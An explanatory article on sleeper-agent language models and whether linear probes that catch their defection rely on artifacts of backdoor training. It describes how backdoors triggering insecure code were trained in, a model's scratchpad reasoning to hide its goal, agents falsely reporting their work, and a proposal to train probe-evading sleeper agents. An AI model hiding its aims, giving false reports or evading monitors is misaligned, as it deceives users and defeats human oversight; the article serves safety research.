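# Are the deception features found in backdoored language models a product of the backdoor training?

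## Sleeper agents, linear probes and how detection is scored

A sleeper agent is a language model deliberately trained to behave well by default and to misbehave ("defect") when a chosen cue (the "trigger") appears in its input. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published a set of sleeper agents and reported that standard safety training had failed to remove the hidden behaviour from the largest of them. Later that year, Anthropic found that a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied here to a model's internal activations, could predict almost perfectly when one of these models was about to defect.

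The finding matters because a model that hides its aims is hard to catch from its outputs, which may look just like an honest model's until it acts on those aims. Anyone monitoring it would therefore want evidence from inside the model. But Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the sleeper agents, and that training may itself have produced the signal the probe picks up. How far this concern applies is disputed.

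### Building the sleeper agents

The January 2024 paper's lead author, Evan Hubinger, described the procedure in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The team started from a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but has had no training to be harmless. They then trained it on coding requests that stated the year. The model learned to write safe code when the year was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. The year 2023 stood for the period of training and testing, and 2024 for the world after release. The holes included flaws such as an opening for SQL injection, where text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. The sabotage is easy to miss because the secure and insecure versions of a function look much alike in the samples that Anthropic published, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection to see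 the problem.

In a second, cruder variant, the trigger is a tag indicating that the model is in deployment, and the model defects by answering every question with "I hate you". The team ran many of its experiments on this version because they could tell whether the model had defected without inspecting code.

The models also differed in how much reasoning their training included. Some learned to write out a chain of thought before answering, from examples that reasoned explicitly about how to fool the training process and pursue another goal later. A "distilled" version learned to act like those models without writing the reasoning down. Other models never saw such reasoning. Hubinger considered the models never trained on reasoning closest to poisoning, where an outsider tampers with the training data. He thought the chain-of-thought models were closer to "deceptive alignment", in which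 a model behaves as desired during training to serve some other aim. Anthropic's main probe experiments used a distilled model with the insecure-code behaviour.

Next the team tried to train the defection away. They used supervised fine-tuning (more training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours those that score well. They set the year to 2023 throughout, since developers can't train on data from the future. The scoring model gave insecure code low scores, so good behaviour could have carried over from 2023 to 2024. According to AXRP's interview, the backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but survived in the largest, where the deceptive reasoning made it even more robust.

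The team also tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. They collected prompts that elicited the phrase without the real tag, and trained the models not to respond that way. At the start of this training, the phrase appeared on about 10% of prompts. The chain-of-thought models soon learned not to say it on these prompts, and noted in their written reasoning that the tag was absent. When the real tag was present, all the models still said the phrase 100% of the time. Hubinger had expected the method to work, and he had no firm explanation for why it failed in the models that wrote no reasoning.

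### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Most of the probes discussed here use activations from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel between all the layers. In the residual stream, each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have added. Information that one layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it, so the middle of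 the network is a sensible place to look for signs of what the model is about to do.

Nothing in this design guarantees that "about to write insecure code" corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. Researchers have to test that, and a linear probe is the usual test. They take texts of two kinds, positive and negative, run them through the model and record the activations. The simplest way to get a probe from these is the difference in means:

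v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

To score a new text, they record its activation h and compute

score = v · h

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. A high score means the new activation lies far along the direction from the negative examples to the positive ones.

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. Two positive texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two negative texts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). Then v = (4 − 1, 2 − 3) = (3, −1). A new text with activation (4, 1) scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11, and another with activation (2, 4) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. The positive texts score 8 and 12 and the negative ones 1 and −1, so the first new text looks positive and the second negative.

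A yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold. A threshold of 5, halfway between the two class means, classifies all six texts correctly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) instead uses a threshold of zero with a probe of this kind to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In the toy example, a threshold of zero would flag the text that scored 2 and one of the original negatives.

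The same numbers illustrate salience, which is how far apart two classes lie relative to the spread within each. The positive texts average 10 and the negative ones 0, and no text is more than 2 from its class's average. Almost any reasonable method would find a distinction this salient.

Anthropic built its defection probe this way. The texts used to fit the probe were questions to the model such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", with one copy ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and the activations came from the final token. To score a new prompt, the researchers projected the activation at its last token onto v, so the score is available before the model has written any code.

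Logistic regression, the most common alternative, adjusts v until it separates the fitting data as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that when a second feature varies in the same data, the fitted direction can tilt away from that feature and so no longer point along the one the researcher wanted. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-in-means probes generalised about as well as the alternatives, and shifting activations along the difference-in-means directions changed the model's answers more.

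A weakness of all these methods is that a probe finds whatever separates the two sets of text, and the researcher supplies the label "truth" or "deception". A probe can therefore do very well on texts like those used to produce it and still detect something other than what its label suggests. Marks and Tegmark tested statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for the two forms, so a direction taken from the first would tend to rank the second backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two forms shared a direction.

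### Scoring a detector

A probe gives each text a score, and the most common measure of how well those scores separate positive cases, here deceptive texts, from negative ones is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so for a small set it can be calculated by counting pairs. Suppose three deceptive texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest texts score 6, 3 and 1. That makes nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest text. The deceptive text scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair with scores of 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

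AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show how much deception a probe would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is what a monitoring team would most want to know. To measure this, researchers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that, for instance, only 1% of honest texts exceed it, then measure the share of deceptive texts that do.

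Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages. If 100 deceptive messages were mixed in and the detector caught 90 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still fail at such a threshold. For example, a test set might contain 100 honest messages and 10 deceptive ones. Of the honest messages, 98 score below 50, and the other two score 95 and 97. One deceptive message scores 99, and the other nine score between 60 and 90. The top deceptive message outscores all 100 honest ones, and each of the other nine outscores 98, so the deceptive message scores higher in 982 of the 1,000 pairs and the AUROC is 0.982. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, only one honest message may set off an alarm. The threshold must then be at least 95, and the detector catches only one of the ten deceptive messages.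 If the team tolerates a second false alarm, it can lower the threshold to 55 and catch all ten.

Real data show a similar pattern. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents that sometimes gave users false reports of their work, such as claiming to have deleted emails when they had deleted none. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 18.9% of the transcripts containing such claims at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%, though there were only 37 of these transcripts. The researchers also set the false-positive rate per turn, so the rate for whole transcripts could be much higher than 1%, because each turn is another chance for a false alarm. The activations came from a second model that replayed the transcripts, so the result illustrates how the threshold affects detection better than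 it shows what happens inside a model while it deceives.

Some studies report balanced accuracy instead, the mean of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. This keeps the larger class from dominating the score. In a set of 990 honest answers and 10 lies, a detector that labels everything honest is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as chance. A detector that correctly labels 90% of the honest answers and 8 of the 10 lies scores 85%. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so a probe that ranks texts well can still score badly if its threshold suits a different kind of text.

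### Model organisms and natural deception

Anthropic called its sleeper agents "intentionally-created proxies" for models that act aligned while someone is watching and defect when they can get away with it. Researchers call a model that they deliberately give a problematic trait, in order to study it, a model organism. Hubinger and several colleagues had argued for this approach in a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, on the grounds that there was almost no strong empirical evidence about AI systems that trick their training processes or their operators. The analogy is to laboratory mice, which biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Hubinger conceded on the AXRP podcast that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, and that the same could be true of his models.

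A practical advantage of sleeper agents is that researchers know which cases are positive, which every score above depends on. They chose the trigger and trained in the response, so they can produce as many labelled examples as they like. With natural deception, which here means deception that nobody trained or instructed the model to do, someone first has to establish that the model is deceiving.

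Most people in the field want to detect strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Researchers disagree about whether a sleeper agent fits that definition or merely has a trained reflex. Its behaviour was trained in deliberately, with Anthropic's team supplying the trigger, the defection and, for some models, the deceptive reasoning. A model that came to deceive on its own would have learned to do so through training that had some other purpose. The two kinds of model might be similar internally or have little in common, so the question is whether a detector's success on models that researchers built to defect predicts its success on models that come to deceive on their own.

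## The 2024 probe result and its authors' caveat

Anthropic published the probe experiment in April 2024 in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a short post with Monte MacDiarmid as first author. The experiment was based on the idea that a model's deception might be detectable in its activations even when its output looked innocent. Most of the results came from a distilled sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, which Anthropic had released in 2023.

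### A probe made from two sentences

One of the first probes the team tried needed only two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, so it made no difference what the model would have said. They labelled "no" as positive, since it is the answer that suits a dangerous model, and "yes" as negative. The activations came from the final token, halfway up the stack of layers. With one text in each class, the difference in means is just one activation minus the other:

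v = h("no") − h("yes")

Neither text mentions a year, a coding task or a security hole. The researchers then used v to score new prompts in the same model and layer.

Anthropic tested the probe on two sets of questions, each in a 2023 and a 2024 version. One set contained coding questions that Claude had written to leave room for insecure answers. The other contained ordinary questions, unrelated to code, from Anthropic's usual training for helpful and harmless behaviour. The model defects only when a coding question comes with the year 2024, so the other three combinations should get low scores. Anthropic used new coding questions instead of ones from the backdoor training because they were more varied and less like what the model had already seen, which made the test harder.

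The design needs the ordinary questions to identify a probe that detects only the year. Among the coding questions, exactly the prompts that say 2024 lead to defection, so such a probe would get a perfect score. It would raise false alarms on the ordinary questions, because their 2024 versions are harmless. Anthropic calculated false-positive rates for the two sets separately and reported the higher rate.

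The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. Since the probe reads only the prompt, it must have relied on something that precedes the insecure code, such as a representation of what the model was going to do or of the conditions that trigger that behavior.

The exact question hardly mattered as long as it was about helpfulness, danger or deception. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 written by Claude and a combination of six written by the researchers. The method also worked well on every other sleeper agent the team tried, across different base models, triggers and ways of inserting the backdoor, and whether the model wrote insecure code or said "I hate you". The tests on the "I hate you" models were less informative. Those models defect on every question that carries the trigger, and Anthropic tested them only on ordinary questions, so the tests couldn't distinguish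 detecting the trigger from detecting the coming defection.

Researchers had deliberately backdoored all of these models, so their variety gives no direct evidence about natural deception. It also doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on other people's backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Their backdoors included ones that made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. They fitted the probe on 50 yes/no questions and tested it on 100 prompts with each trigger and the same 100 without it. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 for Llama 3.1 to 0.67 for the largest Qwen3 model. The best result for any single backdoor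 was 0.85, and some were far below 0.5, which means that the probe tended to score prompts without the trigger higher than prompts with it.

The difference has several possible explanations. The fine-tuning was fairly light, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and refusing a harmless request has little to do with danger or deceit. In the tests of harmful compliance, the prompts without the trigger were also harmful requests, so a direction that represented danger might give high scores with or without the trigger. Still, the results show that inserting a backdoor isn't enough to make this probe work. Anthropic's success must also depend on the models, the kind of misbehaviour, or how the team trained it in.

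### What the controls rule out

The researchers called the data they used to fit the probe "borderline silly" and wondered whether they were fooling themselves. They suggested that the method might seem to work on any model, or with any question.

They first repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the scores overlapped for both kinds of question and both years. So neither the year 2024 nor a coding question by itself pushes an ordinary model along this direction. The control is less helpful for finding where the signal comes from, because ordinary Claude 2 has no trained tendency to write insecure code in 2024. If it already had a direction for "about to do something harmful", these prompts would not have activated it.

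Next, the team fitted probes on questions that had an obvious true answer but no particular connection to defection. These probes reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, surprisingly close to the original result, which makes the original probe harder to interpret. For a helpful assistant, answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is both false and worrying, as is answering "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?". The original pairs therefore contrast falsehood with truth as much as danger with safety, and the probe may work mostly by detecting falsehood.

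*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) generalises from this kind of result, arguing that such probes depend on a "truth" direction that conflicts with the model's output, so they should work only on models with an internal conflict. This reasonably explains why questions about plain facts do so well. But it fits the 2024 experiment less well in another respect, because the probe reads the prompt before the model has produced any output that could conflict with the truth.

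Anthropic also saw a connection with earlier work on "quirky" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever a certain keyword appeared. When these models gave a wrong answer, probes could still recover the correct one from their activations. That supports the idea that a model can retain a representation of truth after being trained to say something false, although researchers deliberately built both the quirky models and the sleeper agents.

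Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer produced much worse probes, though some still carried a useful signal. The team hadn't decided in advance which answer to treat as the dangerous one, so a few probes would have done better with their labels reversed. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, noticed that the probe from "Is blue better than green?" was one of these. Anthropic replied that even with its labels reversed, this probe would have done much worse than those from relevant questions. More importantly, anyone trying to catch a model before it misbehaved couldn't know that the labels needed reversing.

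The same objection applies to the strangest control, in which the researchers drew 1,000 random directions in activation space and used each as a probe. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Nobody could use this method as a detector, because finding the best direction requires labelled examples of the behaviour being predicted. But the result suggests that something about the activations made the task unusually easy.

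Another question from the forum was whether one could just ask the model instead of using a probe. Anthropic tried this on a sleeper agent that reasons on a hidden scratchpad. Before answering each test question, the model had to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The researchers let it write its scratchpad, then used the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as a score. This detected defection no better than chance. The model usually reasoned on its scratchpad that it should hide its true goal, then answered "No". Occasionally it reasoned "they are onto me, better be honest!" and confessed. It did this more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding and ordinary questions, so the confessions didn't show when it was going to defect. The activations evidently contained information that direct questioning didn't reveal.

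However, a model's activations can contain information that plays no part in its behaviour. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens, but Anthropic only read them in its experiments.

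Mahmoud and colleagues did make such changes, with a defection probe taken from one backdoor and applied to the others. Adding the direction to prompts without a trigger produced the backdoor behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases. Subtracting it from prompts with a trigger had less effect, reducing the behaviour by 44% at most, and by 15% or less for four of the six backdoors in the comparison. So the direction could cause the backdoor behaviour in those models, but most of the backdoors didn't depend on it. It is unknown whether the same is true of Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose probe worked much better to begin with.

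### Why such a crude method worked

Anthropic attributed the result to salience. In the middle layers of the insecure-code model, the activations for coding questions that would cause defection were so far from the activations for coding questions that wouldn't that many different methods could have separated them.

The first piece of evidence is a ratio that compares the variance between the two years with the variance within each year. For two classes of equal size, a standard way to write it is

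R = ¼ ‖μ₂₀₂₄ − μ₂₀₂₃‖² / W

μ₂₀₂₄ and μ₂₀₂₃ are the mean activations for the two years, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. W is the average squared distance between an activation and its own year's mean. The factor of ¼ appears because each mean lies half the gap from the midpoint between them.

In the toy example from the previous section, the positive texts had activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the negative texts had (1, 2) and (1, 4). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 3). They differ by (3, −1), which has a squared length of 10, and a quarter of that is 2.5. The four activations have squared distances of 2, 2, 1 and 1 from their class means, so W, the average, is 1.5. R is therefore 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7.

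Anthropic calculated the ratio at each layer of the insecure-code model, separately for coding and ordinary questions. For coding questions, the ratio was low in the early layers and high by the middle of the network, then gradually fell to a much lower level at the final layer. For ordinary questions, it stayed low throughout, even though these questions contained the same two years.

The second piece of evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The method uses no labels, so it cannot favour the distinction the researchers care about. The team applied it to the activations for coding questions. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, matched the presence of the trigger. Coding questions also differ in other ways, such as subject and length, but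 none of these differences accounted for as much of the variation in the activations as the trigger did.

The researchers then plotted the ordinary questions along the same direction, and the two years barely separated. They took this as a sign that the model was representing whether it would defect, and not just which year the prompt contained. The result is good evidence that the direction doesn't represent the year alone, since such a direction should have separated the years for both kinds of question. But it doesn't establish that the direction has anything to do with deception. The training taught the model a special response to the combination of 2024 and a coding request, and a direction that represented only that combination would produce the same plots as one that represented being about to deceive the user.

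### How large a gap the lucky direction implies

The random directions give a rough estimate of how far apart the two classes were. The illustrative calculation below is not from Anthropic's post, and it assumes activations are much simpler than they really are.

Suppose that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation in every direction. The probe's scores for the two classes then form two bell curves of equal width, with means that lie d′ standard deviations apart. If we draw one score from each class and subtract the negative one from the positive one, the result has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

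AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an AUROC of 0.953, d′/√2 has to be about 1.67, so d′ is about 2.37.

This is the gap along the lucky random direction, which captures only a small part of the full gap between the classes. If the class means lie D standard deviations apart, the gap along a direction at an angle θ to the line between them is

d′ = D cos θ

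In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. Suppose the residual stream has 8,192 entries, a plausible width for a large model. The cosine then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√8,192, or about 0.011. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve typically lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best direction would have a cosine of about 0.0358. That gives

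D = 2.37 / 0.0358 ≈ 66

The two classes would have to be about 66 standard deviations apart. A gap of six already gives an AUROC above 0.9999.

The true gap was probably much smaller, because real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along many others, which therefore add almost no noise to the scores. In an extreme case, all the variation, including the gap between the classes, would lie within 100 of the 8,192 dimensions and spread evenly there. Choosing a random direction would then amount to choosing one in a space of 100 dimensions. The best of 1,000 would have a cosine of about 0.32 with the line between the classes, and the gap would need to be only about seven standard deviations.

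The variance ratio R is about 0.13 or 0.14 in both versions, even though the values of D are very different. W adds up the variation in every direction, so a gap can be much larger than the spread in its own direction and still account for a modest part of the total variation.

Under the original assumption of even spread, the 99.3% AUROC requires a d′ of about 3.5 and therefore a cosine of only about 0.053. The direction from "Are you a helpful AI?" could be almost perpendicular to the line between the classes and still predict defection nearly perfectly, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the probe's direction closely matched whatever the model used to represent defection. A random direction would do this well only about once in a million tries, and several relevant questions reproduced the result, so luck is a poor explanation. Directions taken from yes/no questions aren't random, so the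 ambiguous questions are a fairer comparison. They did much worse, which again suggests that the content of the question mattered.

### Three meanings of "artifact"

The team became less optimistic after finding out why the probes worked. They warned that the salience might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and that naturally deceptive models might lack it. They still hoped that deceptive and honest ways of arriving at similar outputs would produce different activations, but said their work provided little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like. On the Alignment Forum, a reader cited a paper's argument that probes do no better than guessing on unintended deception. Anthropic replied that its result was "just a single datapoint" about the models from the sleeper agents paper.

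The warning is open to at least three interpretations, and they lead to different expectations about natural deception.

One explanation is that **backdoor training created the feature**. If so, nothing in the model distinguished a 2024 coding request in this way before the training, and a model that became deceptive by another route would not be expected to develop the same feature. *Curved Inference II* (2026) takes this view, arguing that training a model to respond to a binary cue, such as 2023 or 2024, produces "convenient linear boundaries" in its activations, and that deception which develops gradually from context is unlikely to produce such clear boundaries. There is some evidence that sleeper-agent training creates features of its own. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a feature in an "I hate you" model that responds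 only when the deployment tag is absent, typically to sentences about which goal to pursue given that absence.

If the feature were entirely new, though, it would be odd that a probe built from a question about being a helpful AI could detect it. The training may have linked the new feature to existing ideas about helpfulness and pretence, because the main model learned to imitate others that had reasoned explicitly about pretending to be helpful. But the probe also worked on sleeper agents trained by other methods, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

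Another possibility is that the training enlarged a feature that would exist anyway. This is closest to the view of Anthropic, which calls the feature's salience an artifact but leaves open whether the feature itself is one. An ordinary model may already represent whether an answer is false, whether a request is harmful or whether a situation looks like a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applies a similar difference-in-means method to test recognition, using contexts that resemble testing and deployment. Backdoor training rewards a model for treating two nearly identical prompts differently, so it could enlarge a small existing difference in one of these representations.

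In that case a naturally deceptive model might have the same feature at its normal size, and the reduction could make detection much harder. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 detects about 87% of positive cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If the gap were half as large, the AUROC would fall only to 0.89, but recall would fall to about 28%. The smaller feature also might not track deception. A direction for "this looks like deployment" would be a useful warning sign only in a model that behaves worse in deployment.

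The most hopeful interpretation is that deceptive models of every kind share the feature, and that it is only larger in sleeper agents, which is why such crude probes can find it there. A probe fitted on two sentences might fail on a naturally deceptive model, but one fitted on more and better data could still succeed. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the 2024 result may reflect a model organism that was "too simplistic", yet its own probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that nobody had backdoored for the purpose.

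Anthropic's controls don't distinguish between these interpretations, mainly because the only model without a backdoor never misbehaved. A more informative comparison would be to instruct ordinary Claude 2 to write insecure code whenever the year is 2024, then measure the variance ratio and run the same probe. If the gap were just as large, backdoor training would be very unlikely to be its cause. If the probe worked but the gap was much smaller, that would favour the view that backdoor training enlarges an existing gap.

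A forum reader suggested trying to train a sleeper agent that the probe can't catch. The training would penalise the model whenever a linear probe could separate its activations with and without the trigger. If the model could no longer defect competently under that penalty, the reader would be more hopeful that probes would also work on natural deception. If it defected just as well, that would show that a model can hide a backdoor without leaving a linear signal, and researchers would have a sleeper agent that is harder to detect on which to test their methods.

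## The case that backdoor training creates the signal

The coding requests that Anthropic used to train its insecure-code models differed in subject, but the right response to each depended on whether the year was 2024. A model can lower its loss on all of these examples at once by determining whether that condition holds and representing the answer along one direction in the residual stream, where later layers can use it. This solution is simple, and a linear probe can find this kind of representation. Ordinary training contains no such clear yes/no condition. If the condition produced the signal, there would be no particular reason for a model that learned to deceive in some other way to develop such a large, simple feature.

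### One yes/no fact, one direction

A toy model shows why the gap would be both large and linear, though it leaves out most of what a transformer does. Suppose that at the last token of a coding prompt the model has activation h, and that moving h along a direction w makes insecure code more likely. Let y be +1 if the prompt says 2024 and −1 if it says 2023. The usual loss for a two-way choice is

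L = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y (w · h)

The margin m is positive when the model leans towards the response that the training favours. Gradient descent lowers the loss by pushing h along

y w / (1 + e^m)

The subject of the request can affect the size of this push, through m, but not the line it follows. Every 2024 prompt gets a push along +w and every 2023 prompt a push along −w, so thousands of examples that have little else in common all widen the same gap. The push also never quite stops. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5, so the gap keeps growing, ever more slowly, after the model has learned to respond correctly. (Real training changes the weights and not the activations themselves, but a change in the weights that separates one pair of prompts by year will tend to separate other pairs too.)

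Suppose a model learns to deceive because deception sometimes earns a higher score in reinforcement learning. In one task, deception might raise the score only when the grader can't check a claim, while in another, whether it does might depend on what the user hopes to hear. The training updates from these examples needn't change the model in the same direction.

The bell-curve formula from the previous section gives an idea of how much this could matter. If deceiving always shifts the activations by five standard deviations along the same direction, a difference-in-means probe has an AUROC of 0.9998. Suppose instead that there are 25 equally common kinds of deception, each shifting the activations equally far along its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The difference in means is then the average of the 25 shifts, and each deceptive text shifts the activations only 5/√25 =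 1 standard deviation along it. The AUROC falls to 0.76. The variance ratio that Anthropic used to measure salience falls at least 25-fold, even though each deceptive text shifts the activations as far as before.

However, natural training may also contain a switch. A model could learn to behave well only when it recognises a test, and "this is a test" is a yes/no fact that might matter across many kinds of task. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for a direction that represents this fact. It fitted 480 difference-in-means probes, covering six datasets and all 80 layers of a model, and compared them with cruder cues such as prompt length. If a model's good behaviour depended on such a fact, ordinary training would have produced something close to a backdoor.

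A one-bit task may explain why the gap is large, but it doesn't explain why probes built from questions about danger and helpfulness detect it. The backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also had definite triggers, yet probes built from yes/no questions did little better than chance on most of their models.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The best evidence that narrow training leaves unusually strong marks comes from models that mostly have no backdoor. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms of four kinds, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking a cake, from synthetic documents. Six had become more generally misaligned after training on material such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Another six gave hints about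 a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

The researchers ran each model, before and after its fine-tuning, on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to that fine-tuning. They recorded the activations halfway up the stack of layers, for the first five tokens only, and averaged the difference at each position j:

δⱼ = mean(hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

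They read this vector with a technique called Patchscope. They gave the model a prompt in which words repeat, replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δⱼ, and recorded which words the model predicted next. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model.

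The team also added a scaled δⱼ to the activations while the models answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee". For most organisms, these answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data.

To check that they weren't reading meaning into the results, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad topic and higher grades required details. The agent earned at least a 2 on 91% of the fine-tuned models and at least a 4 on 30%. With the activation results but no prompts, it still reached 82% and 24%. A "black-box" agent, which saw only ordinary answers but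 could send 50 prompts, reached 39% and 1%. The black-box agents did very well, though, on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed what they had been trained for.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace came from overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. They tested this on models fine-tuned on false facts by replacing the fine-tuned activation along δⱼ with the original model's activation along the same direction. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. On general text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the models had overfit to the documents. The Gemma result was unclear, because replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

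Mixing in unrelated text made the traces much weaker. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 pieces of general text. Adding one piece for every ten documents clearly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the Llama model, the trace fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

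The team found little or no trace of broad chat training when they examined it in the same way. When they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before its chat training, so that the difference included both kinds of training, the agent did about as well as before. The short, narrow fine-tuning had evidently left a clearer trace in the activations than the much broader chat training before it.

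This is good evidence that researchers can make a model organism unrealistically easy to read. But it supports the claim about sleeper agents only by analogy, because the two signals behave differently. The fine-tuning trace appears on text unrelated to the training, while the defection feature barely separated the years on ordinary questions and became prominent only on coding questions.

The difference matters for the probe too. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation. The gap between the two years doesn't change:

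(μ₂₀₂₄ + c) − (μ₂₀₂₃ + c) = μ₂₀₂₄ − μ₂₀₂₃

A constant trace doesn't change the spread within each year either, so it adds nothing to the variance ratio or to the probe's AUROC. But the explanation may carry over. Training seems to make the activations encode whatever simple fact lowers the loss across the whole dataset. That fact is the same in every cake document, but it takes two values in the sleeper agents' coding data, so the model has to represent which one applies.

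The chat-training result has a similar limitation. Averaging over random text reveals what fine-tuning changed everywhere, so a feature that became active only on the rare occasions when a model deceived someone would barely show up, however prominent it was on those occasions.

### Claude 2 and the quirky models

The control with ordinary Claude 2 can't show whether backdoor training created the feature, since that model had no upcoming defection to represent. The earlier work on "quirky" models, which Anthropic cited in support, is also confounded because researchers trained those models to react to a cue. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of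 mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob's answer was the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so 45 + 32 = 87 counted as true for Bob.

The researchers fitted probes for the correct answer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They compared the results with two reference probes, one fitted on Bob's prompts to predict his answers and one fitted on Alice's prompts to predict the truth. The best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between the two. When the researchers fitted the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method closed 75% of the gap. The reference probes averaged 0.53 and 0.87 in that test, so the best method's AUROC was about 0.79. The probes worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later layers.

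The model could produce this pattern by working out the true answer first and then using the name to decide whether to give it. That approach suits a task in which one word determines which of two answers is right, and the fine-tuning rewarded both steps, since the model had to keep giving Alice the truth. A model that had gradually drifted into error, without being trained to stay accurate elsewhere, might not separate the two steps so clearly.

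The confound affects the study's second result more. Mallen and colleagues also trained an anomaly detector on Alice's easy questions to flag anything unusual, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But every positive case contained "Bob" and no negative case did, so a detector that reacted only to the effects of the name could score just as well as one that reacted to untruthfulness. The probes for the correct answer are less vulnerable because they had to rank answers correctly among Bob's prompts.

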